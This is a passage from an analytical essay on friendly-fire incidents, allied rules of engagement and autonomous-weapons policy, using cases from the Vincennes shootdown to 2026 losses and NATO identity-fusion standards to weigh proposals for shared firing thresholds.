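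The communication between the warships and the airliner was much worse. Cox counts ten warnings from the Vincennes, seven on the military distress frequency and three on the international one. None went out on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was probably using. In September 1987 the United States had issued a notice telling aircraft in the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies, but nobody knows whether this pilot had received it. Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have known whom they were for. In its report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, the Navy acknowledged that only one message was unmistakable, and the Sides sent that one 40 seconds before the launch.

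This was a miscommunication. The pilot didn't answer because he was busy, tuned to another frequency or unaware that anyone was addressing him, and the Vincennes's crew took his silence as a sign of hostile intent. A common procedure between navies and civil aviation could have reduced the risk without revealing military secrets. It might require warships to call aircraft on the local air traffic control frequency and quote their transponder codes.

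The two sides continued to misread each other after the aircraft was shot down. Rumours spread among Americans, including through intelligence channels, that Iran had used the airliner to hide a fighter or had filled it with people who were already dead. Cox writes that Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate. American officials gave them some reason to doubt that it was an accident. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told a press conference that the Vincennes had been in international waters, and later admitted that it had been in Iranian waters.

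### RAF Tornado ZG710

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry shared evidence with parallel US Army investigations and listed eight contributory factors in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). This case comes closest to the situation that worries people about military AI, because it involved two nations and a machine that misclassified an aircraft.

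The Patriot battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun descending to Ali Al Salem air base. On the Patriot screen it appeared as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

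#### The missile criteria

Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the absence of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because the military had drawn them up to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

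The battery used a definition meant for every possible enemy, although it was fighting only Iraq. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 coalition aircraft fly past a battery every day, that one of them fits the missile profile, and that Iraq fires a real anti-radiation missile at the battery once every 50 days. The battery would have 50 false alarms for every real one, so only about 2% of its alarms would come from missiles.

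IFF greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If 99% of friendly aircraft reply correctly, only one false alarm in 100 remains, or one every 100 days. Two real missiles would arrive in the same period, so an alarm without an IFF reply would be real about two times out of three, and a crew under attack might reasonably fire. But almost all of the crew's confidence would depend on the assumption that friendly IFF equipment rarely fails, which they would have no means of checking.

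Narrower criteria would have made a false alarm less likely before anyone sent an IFF query. They would also have raised the chance of missing an unfamiliar missile, which is presumably why the designers chose broad ones.

#### Rules of engagement and training

The crew obeyed their rules of engagement, but the board blamed the rules, which were not robust enough to stop a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and shooting it down in self-defence. The same symbol identified the target as a missile and marked it as a threat to the battery, so one computer error satisfied both conditions in the rules.

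Training increased the danger because the army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew were fully trained, but on generic threats, not on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been a poor choice against a real missile, and they couldn't tell from their screen whether they were facing one.

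The crew controlled the engagement, but their decision added little because they had no independent source of information. They had the computer's label, an unanswered IFF interrogation and a minute to decide whether to trust the label.

#### The missing IFF reply

The coalition's IFF modes included Mode 4, which was encrypted, and Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.

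The Tornado's ground crew tested its Mode 4 IFF before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. However, the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

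The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor because they made the accident more likely. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, it would not have replied even with the codes loaded, so this factor may have mattered less than the others. A Mode 4 reply, however, would have prevented the engagement.

#### The isolated battery

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had both voice and data links. This left them without the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that, with that picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The crew's isolation might also explain why they had no Mode 1 codes.

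Responsibility for the airspace was divided too. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Patriots. The Tornado returned at the published speed and height, but these had been set without allowing for the positions of the batteries or the area their missiles could cover.

#### Whether a common standard was missing

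Britain and the United States already shared an IFF system, allied doctrine and a single plan for the air campaign. Most of the failures were in how those standards were used. A transponder had no power, a truck of radios was in transit, and codes never reached a battery. That battery had no data link, and an agreement to use compatible links would not have supplied one.

Two gaps look more like missing standards. First, apparently nobody had compared the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles with the routes that coalition aircraft were to fly home, although each was available to some part of the coalition. British pilots couldn't know how to avoid being classified as a missile without knowing the criteria the American system used. Second, no rule required aircraft to confirm in flight that their IFF worked. The head of RAF Strike Command, reviewing the inquiry, recommended that every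 aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off. The two countries could have closed both gaps without adopting the same missile system.

The crew who fired were following the American rules of engagement, so copying those rules into British orders would have achieved nothing. The coalition needed a different rule, such as one requiring confirmation from a second source before an isolated battery could fire on a supposed missile. But a crew that couldn't reach a second source would then have to hold fire while possibly under attack.

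The Patriot crew misidentified the aircraft rather than misjudging the British pilot's intentions, because they thought no pilot was involved. Their error still depended on a signal that meant different things to each side, since the aircraft's silence indicated a fault on board but the crew took it as a sign of a hostile target.

### The German frigate Hessen

In February 2024 two naval operations were protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The United States led Operation Prosperity Guardian, and the European Union had just launched Operation Aspides. The German frigate Hessen, sailing with the EU operation, fired two missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper, and both missed.

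The public account comes from short statements by Germany's defence ministry and press reports, so it is far less reliable than the British findings on the Tornado. According to the ministry, the crew could not identify the drone as friendly and learned only afterwards that it was not hostile. No public information suggests that software launched the missiles without a human decision.

Germany and the United States are both members of NATO, so they shared its identity categories and its IFF standard. The missing information was whose drone was where. A standard that defines "friend" doesn't require a country to tell its allies about every aircraft it is flying.

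What could have prevented the incident depends on the drone's mission, and reports of that mission conflict. If the drone was supporting Prosperity Guardian, the American-led shipping operation, a common air picture for the two operations would probably have shown it to the Hessen. If it was on a separate American mission, the staff of Prosperity Guardian might not have known about it either, in which case connecting the two operations would have made no difference. To prevent the incident, the United States would have had to disclose a flight it may have preferred to keep secret, or keep the drone away from ships that were shooting at drones.

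A cautious crew also has fewer ways to check whether a drone is hostile. The Sides could point a radar at an aircraft and watch for the pilot's reaction. That test loses most of its value when both the harmless and the hostile aircraft are drones, because a Reaper's remote crew may not notice the radar and a Houthi drone would not turn away in response.

### Losses within one force

Friendly-fire incidents also happen within one country's forces, which is evidence against separate national standards being their main cause. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier strike group over the Red Sea while the group was defending itself against Houthi missiles. Both of the jet's crew survived. The cruiser and the jet were both American, served under the same admiral, and used the same IFF standard and the same kind of data link.

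The Navy released its investigation a year later. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the error. Both are failures to put a standard into practice. A ship with the correct radio and procedure can still lose track of its own aircraft if the radio is broken or the crew has hardly practised the procedure with the people at the other end.

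Communication can fail even within one ship. U.S. Fleet Forces Command summarised another investigation from the same deployment, into an F/A-18 that went overboard from the carrier Harry S. Truman in April 2025 as the ship manoeuvred to avoid a missile. The main cause was a brake failure, but poor communication between the bridge, the flight deck and the hangar made the accident worse. The accident did not involve misidentification.

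On 4 December 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft as its preliminary explanation (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that, according to CENTCOM, Iran's Revolutionary Guard had launched several drones and missiles beforehand. It adds that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a pilot's mistake, a wrong label received over a data link or a software fault, so for now the case shows only that such an error can happen within a single nation's forces.

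These losses show that common standards are not enough to prevent friendly fire, and that an ally who adopts American equipment and procedures will also acquire whatever weaknesses the Americans have in using them. The standards may still help, since the Gettysburg might have hit its own aircraft much more often without them.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced the losses the same day and attributed them to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

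Many readers associate "air defenses" with missile batteries on the ground. Kuwait operates the Patriot, and a Patriot had shot down the Tornado over the same country 23 years earlier. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the losses to the risks of automated weapons.

Within two days a different explanation appeared. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports, who said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might be responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gives a similar account from its own unnamed sources. CENTCOM declined to comment to the magazine because the investigation was still under way. The Journal and the magazine may have spoken to the same people, so their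 reports may not be independent confirmations.

Some physical evidence supports this. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* argues that three hits with no deaths suggest small missiles fired from behind. If they were heat-seeking missiles, which don't need to emit a radar signal, the American crews might not have known they were under attack until the first explosion. Kuwaiti F/A-18s were already in the area to defend against drones, and the Americans had their own prior expectation that a nearby Kuwaiti fighter was friendly, so even a radar warning from one might not have alarmed them.

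Video that circulated online appears to show a fight at close range. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) notes that, if the footage is genuine, the pilot was probably close enough to identify the aircraft by eye. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* considers a later, unconfirmed video authentic and also concludes that the aircraft were within visual range.

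Pilots may not recognise an aircraft even when they can see it. According to TWZ, American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. In that case too, the attacking pilots were close enough to see their targets.

These reports weaken the argument that AI caused the losses, because a pilot who fires at short range relies on their own eyesight and judgment. But they don't rule out software. A ground controller might have sent the pilot a hostile label from an automated system, and the pilot might have believed it, as the Patriot crew believed theirs. An investigator would need to know what the controllers told the pilot, whether the F/A-18 sent an IFF query, and whether the F-15Es could answer it.

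By May, the trade press, including Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), was stating the Kuwaiti F/A-18's role as fact. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), in a version updated on 5 October, lists the three F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire but gives no cause. The Pentagon inspector general's September report on equipment losses covered April to June, so it did not include the Kuwaiti case. Until an investigation is published, nobody outside it can say with confidence whether a common standard was missing, present but broken, or irrelevant.

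#### Why allies forgive what rivals do not

The United States responded calmly when Kuwait destroyed three American fighters, and CENTCOM thanked Kuwait for its help the same day. By contrast, Iranians still believe, nearly four decades later, that the USS Vincennes attacked their airliner on purpose.

The lock-on model explains much of this difference. Suppose a shootdown is 100 times as likely when a government intends to attack as when it doesn't, and the United States puts the chance that Kuwait wants to attack American aircraft at one in 10,000. After a shootdown, that chance rises to only about 1%. For a rival that starts with a 10% chance of hostile intent, a shootdown raises it to about 92%. A government is therefore more likely to mistake an error for an attack when a rival makes it than when an ally does. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact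 values.

Allies therefore face the danger mostly in the first two links of the argument, where their systems or crews identify an aircraft differently and somebody fires. The third link, in which one government misreads the other's intentions, rarely occurs between allies. It can easily occur between rivals, and the misreading may then be a bigger problem than the accident itself.

### The limits of accident records

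None of the public accounts describes AI systems from two countries giving conflicting information about the same aircraft, and neither Aegis in 1988 nor Patriot in 2003 used machine learning. The Vincennes's crew misunderstood correct tracking data on the airliner, while the Patriot crew accepted their computer's misclassification of the Tornado.

The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators study failures. Their reports show how often accidents involved a mismatch, but not how often a mismatch leads to an accident, which is what a commander needs to know. Suppose two allies' systems label the same track differently 1,000 times in a year, crews notice and resolve the difference 998 times, and the other two cases end in accidents. Investigators will find a mismatch behind both accidents, and a reader of their reports might conclude that mismatches are deadly, although only one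 in 500 led to an accident.

Records of resolved cases sometimes survive by chance. On 2 June 1988, a month before the airliner was shot down, an Iranian frigate stopped a merchant ship to search it, as it had a legal right to do. The Vincennes ordered the Sides to move in behind the frigate. Carlson's predecessor, Robert Hattan, protested over the radio because he thought the Iranian captain would believe the Americans were trapping him. Headquarters agreed with Hattan, released the Sides from the Vincennes's control and told the cruiser to back off.

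In this episode, two American captains had different expectations of how a rival would read their behaviour, and one of them caught the difference in time. Nobody died, and the formal investigation of the airliner's loss left the episode out. It is known mainly because Hattan and Carlson described it to a journalist four years later. Rogers told a different version, in which he was the cautious one. Navies presumably have many unpublished episodes like this, which would be better evidence of what prevents miscommunication than another accident.

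Counting the accidents doesn't reveal whether common national standards work, either. Excluding the airliner, three of these cases were within American forces (the Black Hawks, the Gettysburg's F/A-18 and the F-16) and three were between allies (the Tornado, the Reaper and the F-15Es). This equal split doesn't rule out the importance of national differences, because American units probably meet American aircraft much more often than allied ones. If they had 20 times as many encounters with American aircraft, each encounter with an ally would have been 20 times as likely to end in an accident. Nobody has published the number of encounters, and six well-known incidents are not a random sample.

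Investigators also depend on what governments release. The Navy at first withheld the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, which mattered for judging how Iran might have understood the cruiser's actions.

A learned classifier would make the investigator's work harder, because it has no written criteria to check. If two allies' classifiers disagreed about an aircraft, investigators would need the exact version of each model, the score it gave, the prior built into its training and the threshold in force at that moment, as well as a recording of the radar signal. Both states would have to save this information before the accident and then agree to share it.

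## National rules on the use of force and what sharing them would change

A crew that believes a contact is dangerous still needs permission to fire. That permission comes from national law and orders, and close allies disagree about when to give it even when humans make every decision. Giving part of the decision to software leaves less time to settle these disagreements.

### How states write rules of engagement

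Rules of engagement combine the international law of armed conflict with domestic law, policy and tactics. A commander may choose which rules to authorise for an operation from a numbered list. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) reproduces an example from a British army presentation on the war in Afghanistan. Rule 421 let soldiers attack anyone who showed hostile intent, which roughly means an intention to attack. Rule 422 covered hostile acts, such as laying mines on a likely patrol route. British units had to apply to headquarters before using either rule until 1 May 2009, when their commander made both available by default. Two forces with the same list of rules can therefore have different permissions on the same day.

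The *Sanremo handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Italy, explains how to draft such rules. The institute designed it for any nation or group of nations to use without security restrictions. A common manual helps allies understand each other's wording, but each government still decides which rules to authorise.

Governments usually keep the authorised rules secret. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, contains only extracts from the standing rules of engagement, because the Pentagon classifies the full text. France has published a *Military Operations Law Manual* with the main rules for its forces, but Gaston found that most countries keep their detailed orders classified even many years later. A rival trying to predict a response has to rely on general law and past behaviour.

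### Force before an attack

Gaston studied how American, French, German and British forces understood self-defence in Afghanistan, drawing on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. All four countries accept that self-defence requires an imminent threat and a necessary, proportionate response, but they disagree about what "imminent" means and whether hostile intent is enough to justify using force.

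| | United States | France, Germany and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of a soldier's self-defence | The state's own right to defend itself | Domestic criminal law |
| Meaning of "imminent" | Not necessarily immediate | Immediate |
| Firing on hostile intent | Self-defence, available by default | Offensive force, which needs authorisation |
| Effect of coalition restrictions | Generally cannot remove the right | Can remove the authorisation |

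Soldiers noticed the difference between national rules. An American military lawyer said that British troops had to wait until a gunman was pulling the trigger, while Americans could fire earlier. A French commander described a shepherd talking on his phone, apparently reporting the position of a convoy. The commander would not have ordered anyone to shoot, but thought many other international forces would have fired.

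The same question arises in air defence. NATO and British examples of hostile intent include moving within range of weapons. In June 2017 the United States justified shooting down an Iranian armed drone and a Syrian fighter jet partly by citing hostile intent. A government whose own forces fire only when facing an immediate attack might mistake such a shot for aggression, as State A did in the lock-on model.

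Afghanistan also offers the best available evidence on what shared rules achieve. NATO's mission there, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), had common rules of engagement that defined hostile act and hostile intent. Many members added national rules that took priority over the shared ones. Gaston concludes that the effect of any rule depended on how each state interpreted and enforced it.

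A restriction that applied to all ISAF troops probably widened the gap between European and American permissions in one respect. From 2009, ISAF's commanders issued directives limiting offensive force in order to reduce civilian deaths. For European troops, firing on hostile intent counted as offensive force, so the directives often ruled it out. For Americans it counted as self-defence, so the directives did not affect it in the same way, although individual American commanders could still tell their soldiers to hold back.

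These findings come from interviews, not a count of shootings. Soldiers also said that training, recent casualties and local conditions affected whether they fired, so law explains only part of the difference.

### Policies on autonomous weapons

States have less experience with rules for machines, and the terms in those rules are looser. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. All weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate,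 because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The directive requires testing and senior review but does not ban any particular weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the department revised it in 2023 (Breaking Defense). The defence secretary can waive its requirements. A law summarised in the AGORA database requires the secretary to report each waiver to Congress's defence committees within 30 days. An ally that has read the directive still can't tell whether a particular American system is operating under a waiver.

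The text may also change every year. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Congress is also working on its own rules. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

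A military's policy on using a drone can matter more than the drone's hardware. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own under an operator's supervision. In practice, an operator has to approve each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Two allies could buy the same drone and run it under different policies, and an observer would see no difference until it fired.

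Germany's governing parties took a firmer line in their 2021 coalition agreement, rejecting lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and promising to press for an international ban. That government left office in 2025, and a coalition agreement binds only the parties that sign it, so the text is weak evidence of what German forces may do now.

China's position sounds similar but covers far fewer weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" system: the weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one that its operators can recall is acceptable, even if it picks its own targets. Germany in 2021 and China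 in 2022 could therefore both have supported a ban on "autonomous weapons" while disagreeing about whether it applied to most of the weapons that armies want.

NATO's six principles of responsible use for military AI include lawfulness, accountability, traceability and governability. Members can adopt all six without agreeing on when a machine may fire. *Shared Responsibility* (The National Interest, 2022) similarly argues that principles and technical standards leave open the choices commanders make in battle.

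### Oktenli's argument

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, uses these differences in an argument about machines that allies operate together. His *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026) starts from the premise that NATO has largely succeeded in making its members' machines work together. Some recent trials support this. The American, British and Australian navies have controlled one another's autonomous craft in exercises, according to Oktenli's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026). But the premise is generous, since CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026) still lists incompatible networks and conflicting classification rules among the recurring problems of coalitions.

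Oktenli argues that NATO has not standardised the authority to act. NATO's principles require accountability, for example, but do not determine whose rule applies when two members' systems act in the same second. This seems right, and ISAF's experience suggests that even detailed common rules leave room for national differences.

The argument also depends on allies having conflicting thresholds. Oktenli contrasts Germany's 2021 agreement with the American directive, and adds that NATO expert bodies have used the term "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. A difference in policy language doesn't prove that two fielded systems would behave differently. Gaston's interviews are stronger evidence of conflicting thresholds, although they concern soldiers rather than AI systems.

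The final premise is that an automated chain of sensors and weapons may act before a commander can consider a conflict between national rules, which the commander could normally settle. Oktenli concludes that nobody has decided beforehand whether authority belongs to the state that owns the weapon, the state whose sensor found the target, or the commander who configured the network. A coalition could therefore carry out a strike that one member's rules forbid, and that member might learn of it only afterwards.

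Commanders keep some authority even when engagements move fast, but they exercise it earlier, before anyone has seen the target, as when a crew switches Patriot to automatic mode. A coalition that treats configuring the network as a command decision could close part of the gap without a new agreement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports a similar shift by arguing that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Military lawyers would then have to review the network as well as the missile.

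Oktenli acknowledges that this is not yet a live crisis. The proposed remedy has four parts:

- Each state declares, in a form that software can read, when it permits a machine to act.
- The shared system applies the most restrictive declared threshold by default.
- It records which threshold it applied at the moment of action.
- Allies practise cases in which their thresholds conflict.

### Three allies and one drone

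Oktenli describes three allies with conflicting rules. In a hypothetical case with a timeline, allies C, D and E defend a group of ships with one automated network. The case shows what follows from each way of choosing between their rules.

- C requires a human to approve each strike.
- D lets the network fire by itself inside an area that an officer has approved in advance.
- E regards firing on an approaching threat as self-defence, which needs no approval.

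E owns the ship that carries the interceptors, C owns the radar, and an officer from D commands the group and configured the network. The network labels an approaching drone hostile 60 seconds before it would hit. The drone will enter the approved area 40 seconds after it is labeled. An interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach it, so it must launch within 50 seconds of the labeling. A human takes 20 seconds to approve a strike on a quiet day, but 90 seconds when many drones arrive together.

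| Whose rule governs | Quiet day | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owner (E) | Fires at once | Fires at once |
| Sensor owner (C) | Fires at 20 seconds | Does not fire in time |
| Commander (D) | Fires at 40 seconds | Fires at 40 seconds |
| Strictest rule | Fires at 40 seconds | Does not fire in time |

Which rule is strictest depends on the situation. D's area limit causes the longer wait on a quiet day, while C's human approval causes it during a mass attack. Oktenli's default therefore can't rely on a single ranking of the allies from permissive to strict. The system would have to check every ally's condition and fire only when all of them are met, which could be stricter than any single ally intended. For example, if the drone stayed outside D's area, the network would hold fire even after a human had approved the strike.

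Delay is useful if the label is wrong. Suppose the drone is a civilian survey aircraft that turns away after 30 seconds. It would already have been destroyed under E's rule, and also under C's rule if the human had trusted the label on a quiet day. It would have survived under D's rule and under the strictest rule.

The result also depends on who brought which equipment. If C supplied the interceptors and E the radar, the system would need human approval under the platform owner's rule (C's) but would fire at once under the sensor owner's (E's), although the drone and the network had not changed. A coalition that reassigns ships every few weeks could change its threshold for firing without anyone deciding to. The host government may also claim a say. Lin-Greenberg (2020) notes in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that it might oppose an ally's use of AI-enabled weapons on its territory.

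A rival would see only whether an interceptor was launched. If E's rule applied, the rival might conclude that all three governments had chosen to fire, although C's rules forbade it. If the strictest rule applied during a mass attack, the rival might think the allies failed to fire because they lacked resolve, when they were delayed by a queue of requests. A log would let the allies establish what had happened, but it would correct the rival's mistake only if they disclosed it and the rival believed them.

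### The same rule with different labels

Shared rules would give allies the same permission to fire on a given class of object, but their systems could still classify the same object differently. Suppose one ally's rules forbid firing on "suspect" tracks, another's allow it, and neither ally may fire on neutral tracks. Both systems label the same 40 tracks suspect, and each labels 15 more suspect that the other labels neutral. If both allies adopted the rule that allows firing on suspect tracks, they would have the same permission for the 40 tracks but different permissions for the other 30.

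| Rules in force | Tracks on which only one ally may fire |
|---|---|
| Each ally keeps its own | 55 |
| Both adopt the permissive rule | 30 |
| Both adopt the strict rule | 0 |

Sharing the permissive rule removes the conflict over the 40 tracks that both systems label suspect. It also creates 15 new conflicts, because the formerly strict ally may now fire on tracks that only its own system suspects. Under its old rule it could not fire on suspect tracks, so that difference in labels caused no conflict. Sharing the strict rule removes every conflict over the 70 tracks, but only because neither ally may fire on any of them, and some may be attackers. The same problem then arises with tracks that only one system labels "hostile", because both allies may still fire on hostile tracks.

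So a common strict rule does more for agreement than a common permissive one, at a cost in protection. Neither corrects a wrong label.

Rehearsals may be the most useful part of Oktenli's proposal because a declaration reveals only differences in rules. An exercise in which two systems receive the same tracks would also reveal differences in labels, provided the organisers record the labels separately from the decision to fire.

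### Objections to a strict default

Holding fire can get people killed. A British soldier told Gaston that a narrow right of self-defence meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". In the three-ally case, the strictest rule fails during a mass attack, when the ships most need protection. Mike Hart, a retired air vice-marshal, wants NATO to delegate targeting authority in advance because its present process would be too slow for a war against an equally strong enemy. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, he envisages hundreds of strikes a day.

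Oktenli's proposal leaves room for some of this, because a default applies only until someone changes it. C could declare in advance that, during a mass attack, it will approve areas instead of individual strikes. Permissive rules have also led to deaths. An American defence department study cited by Gaston found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were a leading cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

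Self-defence is harder to accommodate. The United States treats it as an inherent right that coalition rules generally cannot remove, so it might refuse a default that stopped an American ship from defending itself. The allies could exempt self-defence, but E's rule is a self-defence rule, and the default would hardly restrain anyone if each ally used its own definition of an imminent threat. They would first have to agree on what "imminent" means, and they have not yet agreed on that for their soldiers.

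### Secrecy

Declared thresholds might also leak. Oktenli warns in Global Security Review that a rival could choose provocations that one ally's systems would respond to and another's would not, but recommends in the same article that allies publish national profiles of their rules.

Keeping rules secret gives limited protection, because opponents can also infer them from behaviour. Soldiers told Gaston that Taliban fighters had discovered that some countries' troops could not shoot an unarmed man, so the fighters would fire and then drop their weapons. The rules might be easier to infer from a machine that responds the same way every time than from a soldier, and a rival could test the machine's responses with cheap drones.

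A common default would remove the differences between allies that a rival might exploit, but it would also give the rival a single threshold to stay below. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, has published both sides of a similar debate about NATO and Russia. One side argues that predictable responses would make provocations riskier, and the other that preset triggers could cause escalation when the facts are unclear. Allies could compromise by exchanging thresholds privately and publishing only the procedure for stopping an engagement, from which a rival would learn little about when they fire.

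### Law and politics at home

Governments impose national caveats because they answer to their own courts and voters. European soldiers in Afghanistan often held back for fear of prosecution at home, and no alliance document can remove that risk. Public opinion also differs between countries. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 72% of Germans and 74% of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. Lin-Greenberg expects faster warfare to leave allies less time to negotiate compromises, which is a reason to negotiate before a crisis.

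*Who Fires The Shot?* (Oktenli, 2026) calls full harmonisation among the United States, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea politically impossible, and instead proposes a computable map of each country's authority. States would keep their caveats but declare them. According to CSET, coalitions track caveats in "enormous spreadsheets", which software could replace. But CSET concludes that the main obstacles to using AI in coalitions are political or bureaucratic. A government may prefer to leave a limit unwritten, because a written one can embarrass it in parliament or in court.

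### Judgement in code

Some rules are easy to encode. A computer can check whether a drone is inside a box on a map, whether an authorised officer has approved a strike, or whether the approval has expired. "Hostile intent" is harder to encode, because a shepherd on the phone may be reporting a convoy or calling home. An "appropriate" level of human judgement is harder still, because American officials deliberately left "appropriate" undefined.

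Even an approval that looks precise can leave its scope unclear. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one or need a new human decision first. Two allies could encode the same approval but differ on whether it allows the drones to continue.

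Allies could encode only the conditions that software can check and refer everything else to a human. That would preserve human judgement, but in an engagement lasting seconds, referral would often mean holding fire. The number of cases referred to a human would then matter as much as the declared thresholds, and allies could measure it in exercises before connecting their weapons.

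## Technical standards and trials between allies

Allies can rehearse conflicts between their labels and rules only if their systems can exchange data, and engineers have focused mostly on enabling that exchange. Interoperability has four levels, and two systems can reach one level without reaching the next.

| Level | What two systems need in common | Existing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | A working link and permission to use it | Link 16 radios, NATO exercise networks |
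| Message format | The same fields, units and codes | Link 16's message standards, SAPIENT |
| Shared meaning | The same grounds for a label and the same reading of a score | STANAG 1241 in part, STANAG 4162 more fully |
| Coordinated behaviour | Responses that fit together | Procedures for human crews, but no general standard for machines |

Many systems still fail at the first two levels. *NATO's digital arsenal*, published by the European think tank ECFR, gives the example of a French radar that may be unable to send raw data to an Israeli command system because their manufacturers use different proprietary software. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no data link. The Vincennes had both a link and a common format in 1988, but its crew didn't know that track number 4474 had been reassigned to a different aircraft.

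### How NATO combines identity evidence

STANAG 4162, which defines NATO's Identification Data Combining Process, does the most to establish shared meaning because it lets forces exchange the evidence behind a label. Bodenmüller describes the process for Airbus's defence division in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*. The steps below use invented numbers and only two classes of aircraft. Real systems also distinguish civilian from military aircraft, and non-aligned aircraft from those of either side.

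1. Software attaches a source's report, called a declaration, to a track. Here the declaration is "no IFF reply".
2. A table for that source converts the declaration into a likelihood vector, which lists how probable the declaration would be for each kind of object the source can tell apart. IFF equipment can tell only whether an aircraft has a working transponder. If a working one fails to answer 5% of the time, the vector for "no reply" is 0.05 for aircraft with a working transponder and 1 for aircraft without one.
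3. A second table translates this into the classes a commander cares about. If 95% of friends and no enemies have a working transponder with the right code, the probability of "no reply" is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975 for a friend and 1 for an enemy.
4. The software multiplies the results from different sources. Suppose another sensor picks up a radar signal that 20% of friends and 60% of enemies would emit. The products are 0.0195 for a friend and 0.6 for an enemy.
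5. Bayes' rule brings in the prior, which the standard calls the force mix ratio. If 90% of aircraft in the area are friends, the probability that this one is an enemy is 77%.
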